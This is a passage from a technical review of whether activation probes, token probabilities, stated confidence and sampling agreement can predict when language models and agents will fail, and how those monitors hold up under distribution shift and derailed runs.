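Probes beat simple output measures by more than they beat text classifiers. The probe's lead over raw token probabilities was 0.24 in Kirin's first test and 0.28 in Yuan and colleagues'. Its lead was about 0.12 over the word-frequency classifier and roughly zero over DeBERTa. The earlier results on reasoning chains fit this pattern. David's probe easily beat length and entropy, while the probe in *Knowing Before Saying* beat BERT by less.

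Probes may outperform token probabilities partly because they are trained. A probe learns from labeled attempts how to weigh thousands of numbers, while researchers often use raw entropy. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained the entropy baseline on labels too, to predict whether a model's answers to physics problems depend on a shortcut rather than whether they are right. The trained baseline scored 0.727, and the probe scored only 0.033 higher, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. A text classifier that used word frequencies scored 0.11 below the probe, so text isn't always a stronger baseline than token probabilities.

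A model's raw confidence can also match a probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested code models on problems with both right and wrong attempts. For DiffuCoder, which fills in a program's tokens in any order rather than left to right, the probe scored 0.842 and token entropy scored 0.838, though on only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and token probability scored 0.703.

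*Legible Failures* (2026) tested whether models could keep track of which items in the prompt belong together. Across 16 models, the probe's confidence was only 0.003 better at detecting errors than the gap between the model's top two options. A score based on whether the probe and the model disagreed about the answer beat that gap by 0.079. A probe trained to find the right answer may therefore be more useful than one trained only to predict correctness, at least when the answer is one of a few items in the prompt.

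### Does a model have private knowledge of its own errors?

If a model's activations contain information about its own ability to answer a question, a probe trained on them should predict its errors better than a probe trained on another model's activations for the same question. Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether one model's answer would be right, using either that model's own hidden states or those of another model.

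On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over another model's. One reason is that the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe can learn a lot about one model from another. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own hidden states did better in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5%, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

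This is fairly good evidence that a model's activations contain some private information about which facts it can recall. But in mathematics, the prompt activations seem to reflect mainly how hard the problem is for models in general. The probes used only activations from the question, so this doesn't rule out private information that appears once the model starts reasoning.

Ghasemabadi and Niu have similar evidence from finished answers. They trained Gnosis on Qwen3-1.7B, then ran answers from the larger Qwen3-4B through that smaller model. This scored 0.93 on mathematics and 0.86 on trivia, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 for a version trained on the larger model's own activations. Someone with the text and a smaller model from the same family can therefore get most of the signal.

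A probe may also detect the model's own judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked at cases where the two differ and found that probes trained on correctness often scored wrong answers that the model judged correct higher than right answers that it judged wrong. Such a probe could still be more accurate than the model's stated confidence, but it would miss wrong answers that the model judges correct.

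### Agents

Measuring agreement for agents requires repeating whole runs, which takes a lot of compute, and agreement doesn't always predict failure well. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 100 questions for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama agents. Agreement predicted failure better for all three, but its AUROC for Claude was only 0.65. Stated confidence was close to chance or below it.

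Agreement between runs can even be higher for failures than for successes when an agent keeps repeating a bad plan. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B never solved 31 of 50 airline customer-service tasks. Its failed runs were still moderately similar to one another, and agreement predicted which runs would succeed worse than chance.

Failure is easier to predict from the finished transcript. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software problems used in the coding-agent studies above. The models' stated confidence after the run separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83, and a language model acting as judge reached 0.74 to 0.83. These AUROCs are pooled over tasks, and the predictions come too late to save any computation.

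Confidence stated during a run is less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models working on SWE-bench Verified estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would solve. *Last Step Matters* likewise found that stated confidence, entropy and similar measures were weak predictors until late in long runs.

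Evidence is mixed on whether probes do better than these signals. Ruan and colleagues' probe gave an earlier warning than their behavioral measures, but a simple length baseline beat the probe that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained on Laguna-XS.2's coding runs. Mammen and colleagues made a fair comparison between a probe and output-based confidence, using the same tasks and data splits for both, but they had only one run per task.

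### Ranking and calibration

Probes have a clearer advantage in calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe with the stated confidence of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probe read the hidden state between the end of the reasoning chain and the start of the answer. It was trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested on 1,000 others, with ten attempts at each.

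Qwen3-14B got 73% of the TriviaQA attempts right. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.178, compared with 0.015 for the probe. For Ministral, the figures were 0.247 and 0.023. The probe also ranked attempts better than stated confidence did, and it was better at both calibration and ranking on three other sets of factual questions.

A large calibration gap on familiar questions doesn't prove that the activations hold more information, because the probe was trained on thousands of labeled attempts and the model's stated confidence had no such training. Rescaling the stated confidence with the same labels would probably remove much of the gap on TriviaQA, but it wouldn't improve the ranking. The probe's better AUROC is therefore stronger evidence that it detects information missing from the stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also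 found that probes improved both measures on factual recall and logical reasoning, nearly halving the calibration error and raising AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15.

The probe in Xi and colleagues' experiment mostly detects which questions the model can answer. When they compared only attempts at the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared among the samples. So even at the end of the chain, a well-calibrated probe can be poor at predicting whether an individual attempt is correct.

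### Does combining signals help?

Combining a probe with other signals helps most when the other signals are weak. When *Confidence Without Cause* added hidden states to output-based signals, the AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.772, though the interval for the gain just included zero. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) started from a much stronger baseline, which included stated confidence, a self-check, token probability and an estimate from 20 samples of how reliably the model recalls the topic. Adding a probe raised the AUROC for predicting whether the model's second answer would be right from 0.915 to 0.934. That gain was statistically significant, but an operator who can draw 20 samples may not need the probe.

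Once all four answers to a question had finished, Kirin's early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included the answers' agreement, length and token probabilities, as well as facts about the question. Among answers that all the others agreed with, the probe still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, so it was detecting more than agreement. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, which left little to improve. The probe's advantage over agreement is that it makes its forecast after 48 tokens, while agreement requires several complete attempts.

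Combinations of output-based signals have the same problem. Althoubi trained a classifier on MATH using six signals. Its AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone when averaged over all five benchmarks, but the average difference was 0.000 on the four it hadn't trained on. Adding stated confidence to agreement didn't help in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* either.

### What a probe requires

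A probe takes little extra compute because, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out, it reuses activations the model has already computed. This only helps the model's developer or someone running an open-weight model. A customer with a text-only interface can't get the activations, but can still ask the model how confident it is, sample several answers or use another model to read the transcript.

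The operator also has to collect attempts and check their outcomes. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on 100 problems, and Xi and colleagues used 10,000 questions. Short answers with a known solution are easy to label, but each label for a coding agent requires a complete run and a set of tests. A text classifier also needs labels, while the model's stated confidence or a prompted judge can work without them.

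A new model generally needs a new probe, because the same position in two models' hidden states can mean different things. However, probes can sometimes transfer between closely related models. Kirin trained probes to rank finished answers with Ouro-RLTT and applied them unchanged to two related versions of the model, where their accuracy was within 0.028 of that of probes trained on those versions. A text classifier can read any model's output, but a new model may make different kinds of mistakes from those the classifier learned to recognise.

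Developers can also use a probe during training and then discard it. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence statements in Qwen3-14B's reasoning chains with the probe's scores, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited chains. Its stated confidence then had a calibration error of 0.024 on TriviaQA, down from 0.178. Users of the fine-tuned model don't need access to its activations, but the method requires the ability to retrain the model.

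## Do probes stay reliable on unfamiliar tasks and derailed runs?

Probes often become less reliable on tasks or runs unlike their training data. On harder problems of the same kind, a probe usually still ranks attempts fairly well, but its predicted probabilities of success can be much too high. A new subject or environment can also make the ranking less accurate. Derailed runs are the least studied case. There is some evidence that probes give higher scores to actions that fit an earlier mistake than to actions that correct it.

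### Ranking, calibration and thresholds fail separately

A probe can rank runs equally well on harder tasks and still raise many more false alarms. Suppose the failure scores of successful runs follow a bell curve, and an operator sets the alarm at the level that 5% of them exceed. If every run's score rises by one standard deviation on harder tasks, the order of the runs doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, but 26% of successful runs now set off the alarm.

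Calibration can also fail while the ranking survives, because predicted probabilities depend on how often the model succeeds.

### Harder problems of the same kind

Zhang and colleagues tested each of their probes trained on GSM8K, MATH and logic puzzles on the other datasets, including AIME. They tested the AIME probe only on AIME. All these probes score answers already written, so the results don't show how early a warning could come. The table gives AUROC followed by calibration error for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1.

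| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| AIME | – | – | 0.80 / 0.10 | – |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probe trained on MATH works as well on GSM8K as the probe trained on GSM8K. On AIME it still ranks answers reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration error rises from 0.03 to 0.28. The logic probe has the highest AUROC on AIME but also the worst calibration.

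The main reason is probably that the model is right much less often on AIME. About 70% of its intermediate answers on the MATH test were right, compared with about 12% on AIME, judging by the accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report. A probe learns the usual success rate along with the signs of success. If right answers leave the same kinds of hidden states on both datasets, and wrong answers do too, Bayes' rule gives a correction:

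new odds = old odds × (odds of success on new tasks / odds of success on old tasks)

For example, a predicted probability of 0.85 means odds of 5.7. The odds of success are about 0.14 on AIME and 2.3 on MATH, so the corrected odds are 0.33, or a probability of 0.25. Like other forms of rescaling, the correction leaves the AUROC unchanged. An operator would need to grade some attempts at the new tasks to estimate the success rate, but wouldn't have to retrain the probe.

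The AIME figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems and about 38 of the 323 intermediate answers were right. The calibration error of 0.28 is also the worst among six models. For the other five, the MATH probe's error on AIME ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, and its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Probes can also transfer poorly to easier problems. The MATH probe for the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.87 on AIME but only 0.55 on GSM8K.

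In another test, calibration held up fairly well on harder problems. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained a probe on about 4,000 MATH problems and applied it to 580 Qwen3-8B solutions to AIME and AMC problems. The AUROC was 0.894 and the calibration error was 0.083. However, the probe read the hidden state immediately before the final answer, so stopping a run based on its forecast would have saved almost nothing.

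### A new subject

The GSM8K probe has an AUROC of 0.56 on logic puzzles, which is little better than guessing. Its calibration error there is only 0.10, far lower than on AIME, but a low calibration error on a new subject doesn't show that the probe still works. A probe that gave every answer the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

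Even the probe trained on logic puzzles scores only 0.67 on them, so the MATH probe's 0.63 is a small loss. The logic probe ranks mathematics answers well, at 0.74 to 0.81, so the two subjects must share part of the signal. Across the six models, the GSM8K probe scored between 0.56 and 0.73 on logic puzzles. Like the trivia probes that failed on word problems before generation, these probes can lose most of their ranking ability on a new subject, but it is hard to predict when this will happen.

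A probe's calibration can worsen when questions come from a new source, even if the kind of task stays the same. Sarfati and colleagues also studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Their probe's calibration error was 0.044 on questions like those in its training data, 0.064 on sports questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. The model's stated confidence had larger calibration errors on all three sets, at 0.093, 0.089 and 0.178.

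### A new environment

Mahato and Ren tested how well a probe works when a simulated robot's surroundings change. OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, controlled the robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers ran it 100 times in each condition, on five tasks. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%.

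The researchers trained a linear probe on the runs with the rectangle to recognise steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs of this type, it separated the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. When they used the same probe on runs with a shifted camera image instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. This is still better than chance, so the probe wasn't just detecting the rectangle, but it separated the steps much less reliably.

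Mahato and Ren also tried a monitor that doesn't use activations. It makes small random changes to the image and measures how much the robot's proposed actions vary. Its AUROC was 0.496 with the rectangle, no better than guessing. They give no figure for it under the shifted camera, so we can't tell whether it would have held up better than the probe.

The 0.972 is probably too high. The training and test runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so some test runs may have nearly repeated training runs. The scores also compare steps within failed runs, so they measure how well the probe detects that a failure is close, not how well it identifies which runs will fail. When the software detected no specific error, it recorded the failure at the time limit, which a probe could predict just by counting steps, as in ALFWorld.

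Even in undisturbed runs, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, although Mahato and Ren had set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from those same runs. Some warnings may have been justified, because the robot failed 43% of its undisturbed runs. But a false-alarm rate of 5% per step is very high for a long run. If the steps were independent, a run of 100 steps would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold has to limit false alarms over the whole run, which is why Ruan and colleagues calibrated all their gates together.

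### A context that contains earlier mistakes

An agent's own mistakes can also create conditions unfamiliar to the probe monitoring it. Everything the agent does after a mistake depends on a history that contains it, and a probe trained mostly on error-free histories may make unreliable predictions from such a history.

Kim, In and colleagues tested this in *PAIR* (2026), using Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of tool-use tasks, GTA and ToolBench. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one earlier turn of a finished run so that it looked plausible but was wrong. The inserted errors included faulty reasoning, tool misuse, misread tool output and reliance on outdated information. The rest of the run stayed the same, including the last turn, which the probes had to judge as right or wrong. Any change in a probe's score therefore came from the altered history.

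Linear probes trained on clean runs did much worse when the history contained an error. Classifiers that used attention weights lost less accuracy, but they were less accurate on clean runs. On ToolBench, the hidden-state probes were right 85% to 90% of the time when the error was in the previous turn, but only 60% to 68% when it was at least seven turns back.

Kim and colleagues suggest that hidden states mostly reflect whether a turn is coherent with the history. Suppose an agent misreads a timetable and notes that a flight lands on Tuesday, when it lands on Thursday. A probe that measures coherence would score booking a hotel for Tuesday higher than rechecking the timetable and correcting the date, because the wrong booking fits the history and the correction contradicts it.

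To test this, the researchers built a test set in which the incorrect turns fit the history and the correct turns contradicted it. All three kinds of hidden-state probe scored at or below chance, while the attention-based classifier scored well above it. A monitor with this flaw would be most likely to stop an agent just as it was recovering.

The result is somewhat unclear because Kim and colleagues describe the test in two ways. In the main text, both the right and the wrong turns follow a history with an error. In the appendix, only the right turns do, and the wrong turns follow a clean history. With the second design, a probe that merely detected something odd in the history would also score below chance, whether or not it preferred coherent turns.

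### The proposed repair

PAIR combines two logistic regressions. The first is an ordinary probe on the hidden state h:

s₁ = sigmoid(w₁·h + b₁)

The second receives this score along with a list of attention measurements, a:

s₂ = sigmoid(w₂·[a; s₁] + b₂)

The brackets mean that s₁ is appended to the list. The list contains four numbers for each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention weights): the largest weight, the spread of the weights, the share on the history and the share on the current turn. The second regression trains on both clean and altered runs, so it can learn when to adjust the first score.

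On ToolBench, PAIR had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.765 for the ordinary probe and 0.777 for attention measurements alone. Even at a distance of seven turns or more, it was right about 80% of the time. It also worked on new types of error. When Kim and colleagues left one of the four types out of the second regression's training data, the AUROC on that type fell by at most 0.025. But the calibration error on ToolBench was 0.224, so the scores would need rescaling before anyone used them as probabilities.

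The repair is also more limited than the description suggests. The second regression is linear, so it gives s₁ the same weight in every run. It can raise or lower the result when the attention pattern looks unusual, but it can't ignore or reverse s₁ just for runs whose history contains an error. Training the probes only on clean runs may also cause part of the original problem, and adding derailed runs to the training data would be simpler to try first.

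GPT-4o-mini, not the agent, wrote the errors in this experiment, and the later tool outputs didn't change in response. In a real run, a wrong tool call would usually produce a different output, which might make the error easier for both the agent and the probe to detect. The labels also mark only whether a single turn was right, and an agent can get one turn wrong and still finish the task.

### Detecting a mistake and predicting its consequences

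A probe may detect an error without predicting whether the attempt will recover. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) took arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, and trained linear probes to distinguish the altered contexts from clean ones. The best probes had AUROCs above 0.98 in four small models, one of which was tested both with and without extended reasoning. They detected types of error absent from their training data almost as well.

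The same scores didn't predict which errors would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Signals from token probabilities were no better, and the average log-probability scored only 0.41 to 0.42 on the two Llama models.

The activations may still contain information about recovery, because the researchers trained the probes to find errors, not to predict failure. The outcome label is also a poor match for failure. Under Goel and colleagues' formula, an altered chain counts as a failure only if the model solved the clean version of the problem. The models solved at most 31% of the clean versions, so most of the chains not counted as failures probably had wrong answers too. A probe trained directly on final outcomes would be a much better test.

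### Why statistical guarantees stop applying

Conformal prediction and the binomial bounds used in Ruan and colleagues' cascade both use past runs to limit the error rate on new ones. Suppose an operator has 99 successful calibration runs and sets the alarm at their fifth-highest failure score. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and triggering a false alarm.

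The argument holds regardless of how the probe works, but only if the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information about their scores. If the new tasks are harder, successful runs may have higher failure scores, so that more than 5% of them trigger the alarm. The Clopper-Pearson bound has the same weakness, because it applies only to the pass rate of runs like those in the calibration set. More runs of the old tasks would tighten the bound but wouldn't make it apply to the new tasks.

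An agent's mistakes don't automatically break these guarantees. If the calibration set consists of complete runs, and new runs contain the same kinds of mistakes equally often, the runs are still exchangeable. The guarantees fail if the operator calibrates only on clean runs, or if a new tool, a model update or a harder set of tasks changes which mistakes the agent makes. They also fail if the operator treats the steps of one run as separate examples, because a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. Mahato and Ren call their threshold a calibration rule rather than a safety guarantee, citing both dependence over time and changed conditions.

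A monitor can perform poorly on derailed runs even when its guarantee is valid, because the guarantee covers only the average. Suppose 90% of successful runs contain no serious mistake, and 99% of those pass the monitor. The other 10% recover from a mistake, and only 59% of those pass. The overall pass rate is still 95%, although the monitor stops about four in ten recovered runs. We should expect this pattern if probes score corrections as signs of failure. An operator could check for it by measuring the pass rate of recovered runs separately. The operator would also need to recalibrate the cascade whenever the tasks or the agent changed.

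### Is output-based confidence more robust?

Token probabilities need no training on labeled attempts, so there is no training set for new tasks to differ from. This can make them a better choice than a probe for short answers. For *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. The table shows their results on three sets of short-answer questions. The probe follows Azaria and Mitchell's design and averages the middle-layer hidden states over the answer. They compare it with the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

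The score is the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the least certain ones. Random discarding gives 0 and perfect discarding gives 1.

| Training data for the probe | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Answer probability, Llama-3.1-8B | Probe, Gemma-2-9B | Answer probability, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
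| Mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The probe is slightly better than answer probability for Llama on familiar data, and clearly worse in every other case. Training on a mix of datasets helped more than training on a single one.

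Neither the probe nor answer probability was useful on long answers, such as summaries. The probe's score for Llama fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data, and answer probability was at chance throughout. Results for long answers also depended heavily on how the researchers graded quality. Reasoning chains and agent runs are long too, but their outcomes are usually easier to grade, so it isn't clear how far these results apply to forecasting failures.

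Hidden states still contain information about correctness on new data. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes worked when trained and tested on each dataset separately, so the relationship between hidden states and correctness must differ between datasets. The choice of layer also matters much more on unfamiliar data. In a smaller comparison that averaged the two models, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 on unfamiliar data, while last-layer probes fell from 0.52 to 0.06. Xi and colleagues likewise found that probes closer to the output layers transferred worse. An operator who picks a layer by its score on familiar tasks could easily pick one that works poorly on unfamiliar ones.

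### Code, mathematics and factual questions

The comparison is closer for code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs in Python, C++ and Java, then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each program was correct. They compared the probability of "Yes" with a linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer.

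| Model | Signal | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

The probe's AUROC falls by 0.09 to 0.17 when the programming language changes, while the AUROC of the model's confidence hardly changes. The probe's remaining lead over confidence isn't statistically significant for either model. Much of the signal that carries over to a new language is information about which problems are hard. When Campos and colleagues compared programs for the same problem in a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64.

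They also trained probes to predict whether the model's verdict was right. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench did no better than chance on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve more practical use of software libraries, with an AUROC of 0.48 for both models. To make the probes transfer better, the researchers restricted them to six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict, which they found by swapping parts of the hidden state between programs. This raised the AUROC in a new programming language from 0.668 to 0.728 with Qwen3-Coder, but it didn't help reliably with GPT-OSS-20B or on a new benchmark.

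Probes did better in the mathematics test by Sarfati and colleagues. On the AIME and AMC problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best measure based on token probabilities. The probe's calibration error was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the token-probability measure even after rescaling. But when the researchers trained the same model to state well-calibrated confidence, its stated confidence, after rescaling, had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929, followed by token probabilities at 0.865.

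Stated confidence can fail badly on unfamiliar factual questions. Xi and colleagues found that their TriviaQA probe kept nearly the same calibration error on EntityQ, a set of questions about people, places and things, while the calibration error of the model's stated confidence more than doubled. On SimpleQA, a very hard set, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.661, and the probe's ranking and calibration also got worse. Whether output-based confidence is more robust than a probe therefore depends on how that confidence is measured. Answer probability held up well on short answers, while stated confidence was often far too high.

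### Combining the two signals

An operator can use the probe on familiar tasks and rely more on output-based confidence elsewhere. Stacey and colleagues tested a version of this that gives answer probability more weight the further an answer's hidden state is from the training data. For Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 on everything else, and it was never worse than answer probability alone. It did not help with long answers. The method also ranks each answer against the whole test set, so a live monitor would need a fixed set of earlier answers for comparison.

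Another approach is to change the probe's training target. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, predict how much the meaning of a model's answers would vary if it answered the same question several times. Training them requires repeated samples but no correct answers, so an operator could retrain one on new tasks without grading answers. Like checking whether samples agree, these probes miss mistakes the model makes every time. The main comparison by Stacey and colleagues doesn't include them, so it doesn't show whether the different target makes a probe more robust.

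None of these studies compares a probe with output-based confidence on agent runs derailed by the agent's own mistakes. The arithmetic experiment by Goel and colleagues comes closest, but the researchers inserted the errors and the model had no environment to act in. A direct test would need several runs of each task in which the agent made an early mistake, including some where it recovered and some where it didn't. Comparing the two signals within each task would then show whether either can be used to tell these runs apart.

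## What can be done with a warning?

When a monitor predicts failure, an operator can stop the attempt, restart it, try to correct it or ask a person for help. To choose between these, the operator needs to know not only the probability of failure but also how likely each response is to work and how much damage it would do if the alarm were false. In one experiment, acting on an accurate predictor's warnings cut an agent's success rate by almost half. Researchers have also tried to repair a model's reasoning by changing the hidden states that a probe reads, with little success.

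### What each response requires

| Response | What the operator needs to know besides the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Stop | the value of a success and the cost of finishing |
| Restart | the chance that a new attempt succeeds with the remaining budget |
| Undo a step or steer the model | where the attempt went wrong and how the model reacts to a correction |
| Ask a person | whether the person can fix the problem and what their time is worth |
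| Wait | how often the agent recovers by itself, and whether it could do lasting harm first |

Stopping a run requires the least extra information. If a success is worth $5 and finishing the run would cost another $1, the operator should stop once the chance of success falls below 20%. A calibrated probe is enough for that decision, and the cascade for small agents saved computation this way. But stopping can't turn a failure into a success unless the operator spends the savings on something else.

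### Three kinds of failed chain

Whether another attempt would help depends on why the first one failed. Subhnil and colleagues used the continuation values described earlier to sort the wrong chains of Qwen3-4B, and of an 8-billion-parameter version, into three kinds. For each step t of a chain with T steps, they took the highest value at that step or any later one:

V*_t = max(V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T)

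A chain is lost at the first step where V*_t is 0.1 or less. If V*_t is that low before the first step, Subhnil and colleagues treat the problem as beyond the model's ability. If V*_t never falls that low, the chain was recoverable throughout, and the model could still have reached the right answer from the last point they checked. The remaining chains were lost partway through.

The researchers then tested a probe on these chains. The probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all steps so far and learned only from final answers. The table shows how often it missed a failure, meaning it still estimated the chance of success at 50% or more at the end of a wrong chain.

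| Kind of failed chain | Share of failures, 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B | Missed by the probe, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solvable by this model | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe on the 8B model caught fewer than a quarter of all failures, although its AUROC was 0.81 and its calibration was good. About 83% of the chains were correct, so a calibrated probe seldom puts the chance of success below 50%. An operator could set the warning threshold above 50%, which would catch more failures but also cause more false alarms.

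A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model checked or revised its work, reached an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's score was higher by a statistically significant margin, but the margin was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states.

The probe's pattern of hits and misses limits how much restarts can help. It does best on the rarest kind of failure and misses most of the chains lost at one step, which are far more common and which a new attempt could sometimes fix. Nearly half of the failures it caught at 8B were on problems the model could hardly ever solve. Chains lost at one step may be hard to catch because the model has settled on a wrong answer and its hidden states resemble those behind a right one. After the researchers controlled for the initial chance of success, chain length, answer position and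 difficulty, the difference between these chains and recoverable ones was still 12.5 percentage points at 8B, but only 3.7 points at 4B.

This pattern reversed when the researchers trained a probe to predict how often continuations of wrong chains succeed. The probe gave chains lost at one step lower scores than recoverable ones. The hidden states contain some information about the kind of failure, but a correctness score doesn't reliably show it. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the new labels may not fully explain the reversal.

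Another classifier used a single failed chain to predict whether the model was unable to solve the problem or could have solved it but went wrong in that attempt. This is roughly what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to retry. With a sparse re-encoding of the activations, the classifier's AUROC was 0.72 at 8B, compared with 0.67 for the best predictor that didn't use activations. The same method scored only 0.65 on ordinary hidden states.

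The label "never solvable" is also too strong. The original chains could run to 16,000 tokens, but each continuation stopped at 4,096, so some problems in this group may just need more tokens.

### Finding the step where a chain was lost

To undo a mistake, an operator has to know where it happened. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

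The rule always picks the point a fixed fraction f of the way through the chain. It works fairly well because the losing step tends to come late at both 4B and 8B. At 8B, the median is 75% of the way through.

At 4B, a probe trained to find the losing step of a finished chain came within two steps for 46.3% of 2,289 chains, compared with 46.9% for the rule. It didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points with one version of the training and no significant gain with another. At 8B, the only probe tested scored 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

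A live probe has a harder task because the losing step depends on what happens later. Suppose a chain's continuation values at five points are 0.6, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 and 0. The chain looks lost at the second point, but the model recovers, so the losing step is the fourth. In another chain with the same text up to the second point, the model might never recover, which would make the second point the losing step. A live probe at that point receives the same prefix in both cases, so it gives the same answer. Subhnil and colleagues prove that a probe can identify the losing step exactly only if the prefix already determines whether that step is the losing one.

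They also say that this doesn't explain their own results, since the pointing probe read finished chains. Noisy labels are a likelier reason, because they would make even a good probe seem to miss often. Of the 815 chains labeled as lost at one step based on one set of continuations, 84 were labeled as a different kind of failure based on another set.

Sampling more continuations locates the losing step better than probing does, but it takes much more compute. A search that checked 6.6 prefixes per chain came within two steps of the losing step 80% of the time, though the researchers graded it against the same continuations that had defined the step. An operator who only wants to stop or restart needs the current continuation value, not the losing step.

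The problem is easier after an agent run has ended. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of failed multi-agent runs, each marked with the earliest step that caused the failure. They fed the transcripts to seven open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each step, and took the highest-scoring step as their prediction.

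| Method | Short transcripts (about 9 steps) | Long transcripts (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, prompted | 6–24% | 0–18% |
| Probes on the same small models | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Frontier models, prompted | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The probes found the failing step far more often than the small models did when asked. But prompted frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, did about as well as the probes or better, so a strong model can do this from the text alone, without the activations. Judging by the percentages, the test set had only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so small differences are unreliable.

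These probes had two advantages over a live monitor. Every transcript was a known failure, so the probes didn't have to detect whether anything was wrong, and they could compare all the steps before selecting one. A live monitor could compute the same score after each step, but it couldn't compare that score with the scores of later steps.

Finding the faulty step may not help much with repair. In a test reported in *Agent System Operations* (2026), a tool identified the exact step in all 72 faulty runs, but the system repaired only two more runs with the tool than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the runs that still failed, the agent had done something irreversible before the next check.

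### Steering along the probe's direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and states further along it get higher failure scores. Steering means changing the hidden states while the model writes, so an obvious idea is to push them the other way. Yuan and colleagues tried this with the formula

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. With α = 1, nothing remains of the hidden state in that direction, and larger values reverse it.

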